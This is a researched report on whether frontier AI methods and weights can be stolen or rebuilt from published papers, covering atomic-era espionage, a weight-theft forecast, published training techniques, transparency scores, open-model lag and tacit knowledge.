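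Stolen information can also go unused. A British report explaining that a bomb was feasible reached Moscow in October 1941, as the German army approached the city. The secret police chief, Lavrentiy Beria, suspected a trap, and Kurchatov first saw the report about a year later. Kurchatov could judge its value because the Soviet Union already had excellent physicists. Holloway thinks they could have built a bomb without the intelligence, but more slowly.

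After World War II, scientists who opposed secrecy argued that the most important secret was that an atomic bomb could work, and that the United States had revealed it at Hiroshima. Leslie Groves, the general in charge of the American project, thought industrial know-how was worth protecting because rivals would need time and money to reinvent it. Wellerstein finds some merit in both arguments. AI companies also reveal what is possible whenever they release a product that does something new, as OpenAI did with its first reasoning model, but a thief can still save time by stealing the know-how.

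### The AI 2027 scenario

Dean's forecast, from April 2025, is the most detailed public attempt to describe a future theft of frontier weights. In its scenario, which uses invented companies, China stays about six months behind the leading US company until early 2027, then steals that company's best model and narrows the gap significantly. The US government finds out within a month and helps the company strengthen its security.

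Dean based some of the numbers on polls at security workshops. In November 2024, 21 of 27 participants agreed that a state would most likely steal a US company's frontier weights before 2030. These are informed opinions, but they come from a small group that chose to attend an AI security workshop, so they are weak evidence about the actual probability.

The forecast treats ideas as even harder to protect. For December 2026, it assumes that 2,000 employees of the leading company have access to its most important recent insights and that 20 of them, or 1%, are leaking to China. That is twice the starting rate, which Dean considered roughly consistent with spying among the top people on the Manhattan Project.

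As of early December 2026, the forecast's record is mixed. Dean expected the leading US company to have reached roughly SL3 for its weights by now, which is close to the reported ratings of OpenAI and Anthropic. He also expected China to start merging its AI companies into one national project around mid-2026, but Alibaba, Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Z.AI still release competing models. The scenario places the theft in early 2027, so the lack of a confirmed theft doesn't count against the forecast yet.

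A six-month gap also limits what China could gain. A country that would have built an equally good model in six months saves at most six months by stealing it, unless the model itself speeds up research. Dean assumes it would. In his figures for December 2026, AI makes research twice as fast at the leading US company and one and a half times as fast at its Chinese rival. At those rates, work that would take a year without AI takes the American company six months and the Chinese one eight. If the Chinese company stole the American model and had enough chips to use it as widely, it would save another two months on each such year of work.

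## How much of the know-how behind frontier AI has been published?

Stealing a technique saves a thief no time if a public paper already describes it. As far as outsiders can tell, nearly all the main ideas behind today's leading models are in papers that are free to download. Companies have published much less about how they turn those ideas into a particular model, and many explain less now than they did a few years ago. Nobody can reliably say what percentage of the know-how has been published, because that would require counting the methods companies have kept secret.

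### The main techniques

A scaling law predicts how much a model will improve as its developer adds parameters, data and computing, which helps the developer decide how to spend a training budget. The number of calculations in a training run is roughly

C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. With a hundred times as much computing, a developer can enlarge the model, the dataset or both. In January 2020, OpenAI's researchers recommended putting most of the increase into the model, which would become about 29 times as large, with only 3.5 times as much text. In March 2022, researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, found that it was better to make both ten times as large. Their result goes by the name of Chinchilla, the model they trained to test it.

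A mixture of experts is a model with many specialised parts that uses only a few of them for each token, so it can have more parameters without needing more computing per token. In reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks, a program checks the model's answers. Efficient attention methods reduce the large amount of time or memory that attention needs when the text is long. Storing a finished model's numbers less precisely reduces the computing resources needed to run it.

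| Technique | First published | Publisher | Known use in leading models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | June 2017 | Google | GPT-4, Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3; presumably all newer closed models |
| Scaling laws | January 2020, corrected in March 2022 | OpenAI, then DeepMind | GPT-4, Llama 3; current closed models' formulas are private |
| Mixture of experts in large language models | January 2017 | Google | DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and, according to Google, recent Gemini models |
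| Learning from human feedback | June 2017 | OpenAI and DeepMind | GPT-4, Claude |
| Reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks | November 2024; at large scale, January 2025 | Ai2, then DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1; OpenAI used reinforcement learning for o1 but hasn't published the method |
| FlashAttention | May 2022 | Stanford University and others | Llama 3; closed models unknown |
| Grouped-query attention | May 2023 | Google | Llama 3; closed models unknown |
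| Latent attention | May 2024 | DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3; closed models unknown |
| Running large models with 8-bit numbers | August 2022 | Meta and others | DeepSeek-V3 builds on it; closed models unknown |

The evidence in the last column is weakest for the newest closed models, which matter most. OpenAI confirmed in 2023 that GPT-4 was a transformer and that it had used human feedback, but companies rarely say which variant of a published technique their newest closed model uses. They are very unlikely to have abandoned the transformer altogether, but they could easily have replaced the published forms of attention with something better.

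Reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks is the only row where a product came before the papers. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 but did not publish its training method. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a US non-profit, published a smaller-scale training method in November, and DeepSeek explained in January 2025 how it had trained R1. A workable method was therefore public about four months after o1's release, though OpenAI had presumably been using its own for longer. Nobody outside OpenAI can check how similar the public method is to OpenAI's.

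### Whose ideas went into Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3

Several of the dates in the table come from *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025). Barnett reviewed the technical reports on Meta's Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and their predecessors, and listed 36 pretraining innovations that the developers had used. The list is much longer than the table of famous techniques because it includes lesser-known ones, such as better ways to remove duplicate text and nine methods for splitting a training run across many chips.

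Companies published 29 of the 36 innovations, and universities published seven. Researchers in the United States produced or helped produce 24, and researchers in China produced six. DeepSeek-V3 used 17 of the innovations, of which DeepSeek had developed five. Barnett warns that developers tend to cite their own work, so the Chinese share is probably too high. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, built a leading open model largely from techniques that other organisations had published. If companies stopped publishing, universities might not make up the difference.

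Many of the ideas took little computing to discover. The transformer's inventors ran their experiments on a single machine with eight graphics chips. Barnett estimates that about half of the 36 innovations would still have been possible if nobody could use more than eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, which suggests that a company couldn't have kept them exclusive for long. But among innovations that needed substantial computing to test, the amount needed grew by a factor of about 2.5 each year. If the trend in hardware continues, the typical innovation of 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s, and fewer outsiders will be able to discover it independently. These figures are minimums for the computing researchers used, because papers seldom report failed experiments.

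Barnett left out closed models and post-training. He found all 36 innovations in public papers that public reports had cited, so they were certain to be public. Every attempt to measure the published share has some version of this problem, because researchers can't count methods they don't know about.

According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3, while Meta used eleven times as many (30.8 million), on better chips, for a Llama model that performed about as well or worse. The paper credits latent attention, mixture of experts and mixed-precision calculations for the saving, and DeepSeek has described all three publicly. Mixture of experts alone could explain most of it, because V3 uses about 37 billion of its parameters for each token, whereas Llama uses all 405 billion. That makes a large saving plausible, although some people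 doubt DeepSeek's figures. Google had published the basic idea of mixture of experts seven years before Meta released that Llama model, so publishing a technique doesn't mean that every company will use it.

### How much did each idea contribute?

Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that better methods made pretraining 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which innovations contributed most to that gain.

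The researchers began with a small, modern transformer and undid one improvement at a time, such as the optimiser (the rule for adjusting the weights) or the way the model keeps track of word order. For each change, they measured how much more computing the model needed to reach the same accuracy. Most of the improvements reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of two. Because their effects overlapped, the improvements and the switch to the transformer together gave a 7.9-fold gain at this small scale, rather than the 21.7-fold gain expected from multiplying the separate results.

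That left most of the 22,000 unexplained. Gundlach and colleagues then trained transformers and LSTMs, the older kind of network that transformers replaced, at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extending the trend to the computing budgets of 2023 gives a factor of 352. They calculated that the Chinchilla correction added another factor of 3.7 at that scale, and everything else they counted added a factor of 2.6. The product of these factors is about 3,360, and the original estimate was 6.5 times larger.

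Because the factors multiply, the fair way to divide credit among them is in proportion to their logarithms, so a hundredfold gain counts twice as much as a tenfold one.

| Source of the gain, 2012 to 2023 | Factor | Share of the 22,000-fold gain | Share, leaving out the transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 352 | 59% | – |
| Chinchilla correction | 3.7 | 13% | 32% |
| Other changes counted | 2.6 | 10% | 23% |
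| Unexplained | 6.5 | 19% | 45% |

Gundlach and colleagues report that the transformer and the Chinchilla correction account for 88% of the gains they could explain. That is 72% of Ho's full estimate. Google published the transformer, and DeepMind gave up a large advantage by publishing the correction. If public methods become three times as efficient each year, a company that kept a 3.7-fold efficiency gain secret would stay ahead for about 14 months.

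The result seems to support the claim that the important ideas are public, but this depends on the starting point. Every AI company has had the transformer since 2017, and counting only the gains made on top of it raises the unexplained share from 19% to 45%.

This doesn't mean that 45% is secret. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the missing factor could come from better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, many small innovations, or errors in their own extrapolation. It may also not exist. They cite an analysis by Parker Whitfill arguing that Ho's estimate could be about ten times too high, which would make the total only 2,200, less than they have already explained. Ho's estimate could also miss secret methods, because it is based on published literature and would reflect such a method only if a company had reported results for the model that used it.

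The extrapolation is the weakest part of the study. The largest model Gundlach and colleagues trained in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and they extended their trend lines to about a million times the amount of computing at which the lines begin. When they varied the difference between the trends by 25% in either direction, the two big changes still accounted for most of the gain, though the size of that gain could change a lot. They also assumed that developers followed OpenAI's scaling law until DeepMind corrected it, but for many models nobody outside the company knows which rule the developer used.

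*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats it as settled that algorithmic progress has mostly favoured large training runs. The experiments behind this claim are too small to really settle it, but if it's true, companies with a lot of computing power gain the most from published ideas.

The study's figures also cover only 2012 to 2023, which may have been a more open period than the present one. The study cites an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, and OpenAI made that move without publishing its method.

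### Did the progress come from better data?

Gundlach and colleagues measured how accurately a model predicts text. They didn't test different training datasets, so they couldn't measure the benefit of better ones. Patel and Han (2026) tested this in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public recipe for building a model and one public dataset. They trained small models on the different combinations of recipe and dataset and compared their scores on ten fairly easy tests.

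With the largest computing budget tested, switching from the 2019 dataset to the 2025 one was equivalent to a 12-fold increase in computing, and switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 one was equivalent to a 3.7-fold increase. The reported annual rate for changing both at once comes to only about 15-fold over six years, well below the 44-fold obtained by multiplying the two.

The datasets they used show how much public knowledge has improved. OpenWebText, from 2019, had only about nine billion tokens, taken from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. UltraFineWeb, from 2025, draws on broad scrapes of the web, filtered by a program trained to predict which text would improve a model. But if data is the main source of progress, it is harder to argue that most of the know-how is public, because companies disclose less about their data than about almost anything else.

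Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also suggests that most software progress may come from better data and a handful of changes that help most at large scale. It warns that relaxing some of the usual assumptions could change estimates of software progress by nearly a factor of ten. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) makes a similar argument about pretraining, but cites signs that new designs have begun to contribute more. Its examples include DeepSeek's latent attention and the Muon optimiser, both of which are public.

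Patel and Han think the main benefit of research on model design was to make very large training runs possible, which small experiments can't show. Mediocre text may also hurt a large model less than a small one, so careful filtering could matter less to the leading companies. The experiment didn't cover text written by other models, material that companies buy from experts, or reinforcement learning, which Patel and Han credit with many of the gains of the past two years. The companies' private methods probably differ most from public ones in these areas.

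### What companies have stopped explaining

In 2020, OpenAI published GPT-3's number of parameters, the sources of its training text and the proportion of each. Its 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, most details of its architecture, the hardware, the amount of computing, the data and the training method. OpenAI said it withheld these details because of competition and safety.

Google, which had published the transformer, later became more careful about publishing too. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was holding back strategically important papers on generative AI for six months. One of its researchers told the newspaper that they couldn't imagine the company publishing the transformer papers now. Everyone still gets the methods eventually, but six months is enough time for Google to use a technique in a new model before competitors read about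 it.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is an attempt to measure such changes. Its researchers, from Stanford and other universities, give each company up to 100 points for disclosing specific facts about its leading model and how people use it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports the third round of scores.

| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Highest score |
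|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

Between 2024 and 2025, Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14, while Google and Anthropic lost about five each. Scores varied widely around the average. IBM, which isn't among the companies that train the most capable models, scored 95, while xAI scored 14.

The scores fell partly because the questions changed. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers revised the questions in 2025 and made some harder to satisfy. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) advises caution about the comparison for this reason. The earlier rise was also partly artificial, because in 2024 the researchers began asking companies to submit reports, and many disclosed new facts in the process.

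But some of the decline is real. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report when the researchers approached them fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Wan and colleagues also found that some companies had stopped disclosing information they used to disclose. In 2024, AI21 Labs stated how much computing it used for training, but in 2025 it did not, though it remained one of the most open companies overall. Google, OpenAI, xAI and three others scored zero for disclosing basic information about their models, such as size and architecture.

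The index is a poor measure of published technique. Only 34 of its 100 questions are about what goes into a model, and some of those concern energy use or data workers' pay, which a company could disclose without helping a competitor build anything. DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26, although both have published methods that other developers use.

Code is a more direct measure, and most of the code behind the best models is no longer published. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, and only four with fully open code. In 2020 the two groups were about the same size. Academic publishing kept growing over the same period, and China's share of the 100 most-cited AI papers rose from 33 in 2021 to 41 in 2024.

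### What the open developers publish

Chinese companies now publish much of the detail that American ones used to. DeepSeek's report on V3 explains the layout of the network, how the company trained it with 8-bit numbers and how it kept its chips busy. In early 2025 DeepSeek also released some of the software it uses to train and run models. Moonshot's report on Kimi K2 describes how the company adapted the Muon optimiser to keep a very large training run stable. Kimi K3 also came with a detailed report. Alibaba's report on Qwen3 sets out four stages of post-training and the purpose of each.

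These reports are very useful to an experienced team, but they're incomplete. For instance, DeepSeek says it trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens but hasn't released the text or the programs that selected it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the full account of the data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

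A few projects publish much more. Ai2 releases the data, training code and intermediate versions of its Olmo models as well as the final weights. A Swiss public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and code. Other researchers can inspect every stage of these projects, including choices that a company would normally leave out of a report.

The fully open models are smaller than the leading ones, but they can still perform well. Stanford HAI reports that Ai2's Olmo 3.1 Think, with 32 billion parameters, matches xAI's Grok 4, which has nearly 90 times as many, on several tests, and credits careful selection of the training data. Grok 4 dates from July 2025, and Olmo may not match it on other tests. But Ai2 has published its methods from beginning to end, so at least that level of performance no longer depends on any company's secrets.

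### What is missing from the papers

The biggest gap in what has been published is probably the data mixture. A company may say that it used web pages, books and computer code without saying how much of each, in what order, or how it decided which pages to delete. It may also rewrite text with another model or buy new material from experts. Wan and colleagues found that training data was one of the most opaque subjects in their index. They also found that no company adequately discloses how far its training data overlaps with the tests it reports, so outsiders can't always tell whether a high score reflects a better method.

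Post-training depends on another kind of unpublished material, the environments in which a model practises. To teach a model to program, for example, a developer needs thousands of realistic tasks, computers on which the model can attempt them, and checks that it can't easily cheat. The reinforcement learning formula fits in a few lines of a paper, but building the tasks takes far more work, and companies have good reason to keep the best ones private. Anthropic claims that Alibaba used Claude to help develop such environments, which suggests that Alibaba needed more than the formula.

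Companies have published the principles of large-scale engineering, including most of the methods Barnett lists for dividing a model among chips. They have published less of the software that applies those principles to their own data centres, finds failing chips and restarts a run with little lost time. Much of what Linwei Ding took from Google concerned this kind of software. Google had published papers on training across many chips, but not its internal designs for managing those chips.

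Settings also matter more than a summary of a method suggests. Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to scale up a transformer with one older optimiser when they used batches of more than 128 examples. Other researchers have since found that, with the right settings, that optimiser does almost as well as the modern one. Someone who tried it with the wrong settings could reasonably have concluded that it didn't work. Patel and Han had to search for suitable learning rates, which control how much each training step changes the weights, for every recipe except Olmo 2, for which Ai2 had published settings for small models.

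Failed experiments are the least visible part of the know-how. A paper usually describes the version that worked, and a company has little reason to tell its competitors which approaches failed. Knowing what failed may be becoming more important. If the best ideas show their advantage only at large scale, as Gundlach and colleagues argue, small experiments can't reliably identify them. Researchers could publish 20 ways to improve attention, and only a company that had tried them in very large models would know which two were worth using.

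The lag between open and closed models gives a rough idea of how much closed developers gain from their unpublished methods. Mozilla puts the lag at about 4.4 months, measured by the length of the tasks that models can complete, and cites an average of about four months from Epoch AI. If unpublished methods gave closed developers an enormous advantage, open models would probably be further behind. But closed developers also have more computing power, which should account for part of their lead. Some open developers have trained on closed models' answers, which makes the lag shorter than it would be with public knowledge alone. Open developers also use unpublished methods of their own, so the lag doesn't show how far behind a newcomer with only the published papers would be.

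## Does a published method let others build the same system?

In January 2025, four months after OpenAI released o1 without explaining its method, DeepSeek released R1 with its weights and a paper explaining how it was trained. These releases are the closest we have to an experiment on the effect of publishing a method. The gap between o1 and R1 gives some idea of how quickly a competitor can follow a product whose method is secret, and the open projects that then copied R1 can be used to judge how much a published method helps.

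### From o1 to R1

In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 was about level with o1 in competition mathematics and programming, and slightly behind it in science. But *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which uses a set of unusual programming tasks, calls R1 the first really capable open reasoning model and finds that it didn't fully catch up. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. That is surely an exaggeration, but matching a model on questions with checkable answers is easier than matching its usefulness.

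DeepSeek had a head start because it had published GRPO, the reinforcement learning method behind R1, in February 2024, seven months before o1 came out. OpenAI also revealed the general approach when it announced o1, saying it had used reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason in steps and showing that results improved with more training and more thinking time. Epoch AI compares this kind of help to the four-minute mile, because rivals try harder once they know something can be done.

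DeepSeek may have had more help than the news of o1, since OpenAI accuses it of training on o1's reasoning traces, which DeepSeek denies. If OpenAI is right, R1 is partly a copy and so weaker evidence that a company can rediscover a secret method by itself. If only the news helped, OpenAI could hardly have prevented that while selling o1. In either case, keeping the method secret didn't stop a competitor from releasing a similar model four months after o1.

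### What others did with DeepSeek's recipe

The core of the recipe is short. The model answers each question 16 times, and a program checks the final answers. GRPO then compares each answer's reward with those of the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

If four of the 16 answers are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer then has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes answers like the right ones more likely and answers like the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about solving that question. The developer therefore needs many questions that the model gets right only some of the time.

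According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), this method raised a trial model's score on the AIME mathematics competition from 15.6% to 77.9%. The trial model's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English. For R1 itself, DeepSeek added training on thousands of more readable examples, a stage of ordinary fine-tuning and a second round of reinforcement learning.

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) note in *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* that DeepSeek hadn't released the training data or the settings for either kind of training. A longer version of DeepSeek's R1 paper now gives many of the settings. It also describes the training questions, including 26,000 in mathematics and 17,000 in competitive programming, but doesn't include them.

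The longer version also shows how much one setting can matter. DeepSeek compared GRPO with PPO, an older and widely used method. PPO did considerably worse with the setting at 0.95, the default in most open-source programs, but came close to matching GRPO when DeepSeek changed it to 1.

*DAPO* (2025), by Yu, Zhang and colleagues at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, describes how such omissions affected an attempt to match DeepSeek's results. The team applied GRPO to Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B and scored only 30% on AIME, while DeepSeek had reported 47% from the same starting model. After several changes, such as dropping questions that the model always or never solved, the team reached 50%. The published method therefore left a strong team well short of DeepSeek's score at first, but the team passed that score and released its paper, code and data within about two months of R1's release.

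This result also eases the doubt about o1, because the recipe evidently works without o1's answers. Alibaba released Qwen2.5 only a week after OpenAI released the first version of o1, so Qwen2.5 can't have learned much from those answers.

Other teams took an easier route. They distilled R1 into smaller models, which DeepSeek allowed and had also done itself. Zhang and colleagues collected the results, including these for models with 32 billion parameters:

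| Project | Training examples | Score on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own small model | 800,000 | 72.6% |
| Light-R1 | 76,000, then 3,600 harder ones | 73.0% |
| AM | 1.4 million | 72.7% |
| OpenThoughts | 114,000 | 68.0% |
| Bespoke-Stratos | 16,700 | 63.3% |
| LIMO | 817 | 57.1% |
| s1K-1.1 | 1,000 | 56.7% |

Two of the projects matched DeepSeek within about 100 days, and even a thousand well-chosen examples improved results considerably. The comparison somewhat overstates how well the copies did, because most of them started from a version of Qwen that had already been through post-training, whereas DeepSeek started from one that had not. Only Light-R1 and LIMO reported removing likely test questions from their data. With models of seven billion parameters, the copies scored much lower, between 20% and 37% against DeepSeek's 55.5%.

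These projects needed R1 itself as a teacher, so they show what people can do with an open model, which is more than they could do with a paper alone. The projects that used reinforcement learning are a better test of the published method, but none of the 15 that Zhang and colleagues compare trained a model with more than 32 billion parameters. DeepSeek's base model has 671 billion. Outsiders reproduced the method fairly quickly, but they didn't rebuild R1 in these projects.

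### How far behind are open models?

Since R1, several groups have measured how long open-weight models take to catch up with the best closed ones.

| Measured by | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Cyber tasks, models of January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
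| AISI | Cyber tasks, models of April and June 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Cyber tasks, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch AI bases its general figures on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. For the 2026 figure, it took the best open model available on each day and found the last day when that model would have been level with the best model of any kind. It counted the open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of estimates from randomly resampled test results. This rule is generous to open models, and requiring them to have the higher score outright would make the lag six months.

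Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6. It beat GPT-5, which was then eight months old, but not Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025. By score alone, it was at least five months behind at release.

The lag looks even longer when measured in points. Open models trailed by an average of eight points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. The true lag may be longer than any of these figures, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and closed developers don't always release their best models. In another count from Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

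The cyber figures for 2025 and mid-2026 come from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, compares models on 70 short tasks ranging from beginner to expert level. On these tasks, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. AISI also tested models on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in this attack as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it used fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

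AISI warned that its result doesn't predict how soon open models will match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which made unusually large advances in cyber ability in April 2026. A first indication comes from Kimi K3, which beat GLM-5.2 in a joint British and American government test but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, according to The Decoder. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives the latest estimate of the lag, which is six to seven months for GLM-5.3.

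### What else could explain the catching up?

A short lag could result from developers rebuilding each other's systems from published papers, but it could also have several other causes.

| Explanation | How it would shorten the lag | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Published methods | Followers skip much of the research | DeepSeek-V3 relied largely on techniques from other organisations' papers |
| Computing power | Followers can train larger models and test more ideas | The computing gap seems to have stayed about the same, so it could explain a steady lag |
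| Hiring | New staff bring what they learned elsewhere | Researchers move between companies in both directions |
| Distillation | The leader's answers become training data | Chinese researchers have described doing it; US agencies allege it on a large scale |
| Theft | Followers get weights, code or recipes | No public case involves a frontier model's weights |
| Independent discovery | Several teams have the same idea at about the same time | DeepSeek published GRPO before o1 appeared |
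| Training for the tests | Scores rise faster than real ability | Open models do worse on private tests |

Several of these explanations are probably true at once. The lag alone can't separate them, but timing helps a little. Epoch AI points out that even a company that instantly understood a competitor's method would need perhaps three months for a new training run. A four-month lag would therefore leave one month to learn the method and prepare the run. Followers who catch up this fast can't have waited for the leader to publish. They must already have known most of what they needed, whether from older papers, their own research, new staff or less legitimate sources.

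Other teams have also matched or nearly matched systems whose makers had published little or nothing about their methods. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months, despite limited public information about how it worked. OpenAI kept its methods for both GPT-4 and o1 secret. An open model, Meta's Llama 3 405B, matched GPT-4 after more than a year, but R1 came close to the first version of o1 after only four months.

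Computing power may explain the difference. Matching GPT-4 took an enormous pretraining run. DeepSeek already had a strong base model, and it later reported that the extra training to turn this model into R1 cost just $294,000. A secret method is probably a weaker barrier when competitors can test their guesses cheaply.

If followers depended mainly on papers from the leading American companies, the lag should have grown as those companies published less. It grew from three months to four, but that change is too small to mean much, because the choice of rule for measuring the lag can add two months. This is some evidence against a large role for the leaders' recent papers, but not against one for older papers or for the detailed reports that Chinese developers publish and read.

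### What written instructions leave out

Sociologists have long argued that written instructions are seldom enough to reproduce difficult technology. Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to build the TEA laser, a gas laser developed at a Canadian defence laboratory. In *The TEA Set* (1974), he reports that nobody he spoke to had built a working one from written sources alone. Everyone who succeeded had been in contact with someone who had already built one. Advice from people who understood the laser but had never made it work wasn't enough. The circuit diagrams, for example, didn't show the length of one electrical connection. It had to be short, but at first nobody knew that the length mattered.

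Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi made a similar argument about a much larger project in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). They interviewed American weapons designers, who said their work depended on judgement that takes years to acquire. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that if everyone with that judgement retired without training successors, later generations would have to partly reinvent the bomb, even if they had the documents. British scientists had worked on the American project during the war, but Britain still took from January 1947 to October 1952 to test its own bomb, longer than the American project took. Britain also had less money and had to make its own plutonium, so missing skill explains only part of the delay.

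A well-known counterexample comes from the 1960s, when an American weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no experience in the field to design a nuclear bomb from public sources. Their design reportedly would have worked, but they didn't have to build or test it, and MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument applies most strongly to those steps.

Edward Raff tried to reproduce 255 machine learning papers without using their authors' code, and reported in *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (2019) that he had succeeded with 63.5%. When he wrote to the authors with questions, he succeeded in about 85% of cases where they answered and about 4% where they didn't. Authors who reply may also write clearer papers, so the answers may not explain the whole difference. Still, the large gap fits Collins's finding that people need to talk to someone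 who has done the work.

Raff mostly reproduced small experiments. Training a large model also requires keeping a large computer cluster running. OpenAI described GPT-3 in some detail in May 2020, and Meta released a model of the same size, OPT-175B, two years later, though it may not have been trying for all of that time. Meta's published log describes problems that its engineers couldn't have learned to handle from the GPT-3 paper. In about two months of training, hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts, and the engineers repeatedly had to decide how to rescue a run that was going wrong.

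Companies now also test whether AI agents can reproduce research. For *PaperBench* (2025), OpenAI gave agents 20 recent machine learning papers and asked them to write the code and repeat the main experiments from scratch. The best agent scored 21%. On three of the papers, researchers with or studying for doctorates scored 41% after 48 hours of work. Much better models have since replaced all those tested, so agents can probably do more now. The human score may stay useful for longer, because it shows how far skilled people get in that time with only a paper.

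### Code, colleagues and AI assistants

Unlike a laser, a program can be downloaded in full, including any settings whose importance its developer never noticed. Researchers who release their code therefore share some of the knowledge that Collins found missing from written accounts.

The effect of releasing code is clear in tests of AI agents. *CORE-Bench*, from researchers at Princeton University, gives an agent a paper's code and data and asks it to run the program and report the results. The best agent solved about a fifth of the hardest tasks in 2024. By the end of 2025, a newer agent had solved 95% of them, after the researchers corrected grading errors. These scores aren't directly comparable with those from tests that require agents to write the code themselves, because running existing code is much easier. That is also why released code is so useful.

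Released weights help even more. The teams that fine-tuned models on R1's answers didn't have to repeat DeepSeek's reinforcement learning at all.

People who change jobs aren't allowed to take files, but they still carry know-how that isn't in the code or the weights, such as which experiments failed. California, where many of the leading developers are based, generally doesn't enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. Epoch AI notes that researchers often move from companies with a lot of computing power to companies with less, for example from OpenAI to Mistral. ByteDance and Tencent both recruited senior researchers from American companies in 2025.

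Researchers also move to American companies, which pay more. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Hiring therefore spreads know-how, but it may help the leading companies as much as those behind them.

Meta's recent history suggests how valuable the right people are. In April 2025, Meta had plenty of chips and could read the same papers as everyone else. Its Llama 4 Scout, one of two models it released that month, scored 130.6 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, while OpenAI's o3 scored 147.3. That summer, Meta recruited heavily from its competitors. In April 2026, it released Muse Spark, which scored 155.1, only about a point below GPT-5.4 from the month before. Meta also spent more on computing and reorganised its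 research, so the new staff don't explain all of the improvement. But its access to published papers hadn't changed, and in 2025 that access clearly hadn't been enough to match OpenAI.

AI assistants are the newest way for a team to get skills it lacks. They are trained on most of the public code and can explain an error message or suggest a setting. This helps a weak team more than a strong one, which already has people who can do this. Assistants are probably less helpful with problems nobody has written about, such as how a particular training run fails on ten thousand chips. Developers can also cut a group off from the best assistants, as Cursor did with HexagonalRodent, but not from an open model.

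### Who could use the knowledge?

Computing power is the easiest difference between possible users to estimate. Epoch AI estimates that training R1, including its base model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations, and speculates that o1 took ten times as many. If one chip does 400 trillion useful calculations a second, training R1 would take about 1,300 chips running for 90 days, and training o1 would take about 13,000. At an assumed $30,000 each, the chips would cost about $39 million for R1 and $390 million for o1.

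These figures cover only the final training. MiniMax and Zhipu spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests that even with published research, they still have to find out what works on their own systems.

| | Rich AI company | Mid-sized state | North Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Tens of thousands or more | Hundreds to thousands | Unknown; export controls and sanctions restrict supply |
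| Experienced staff | Hundreds, with more available to hire | A small group, mostly academics | No public evidence of anyone who has trained a large model |
| Likely use of a published method | Test it, then use it in the next large model | Train a medium-sized model or adapt an open one | Adapt an open model |
| Main thing missing | Competitors' unpublished results | Chips and engineers for very large runs | Chips, experience and contact with other researchers |

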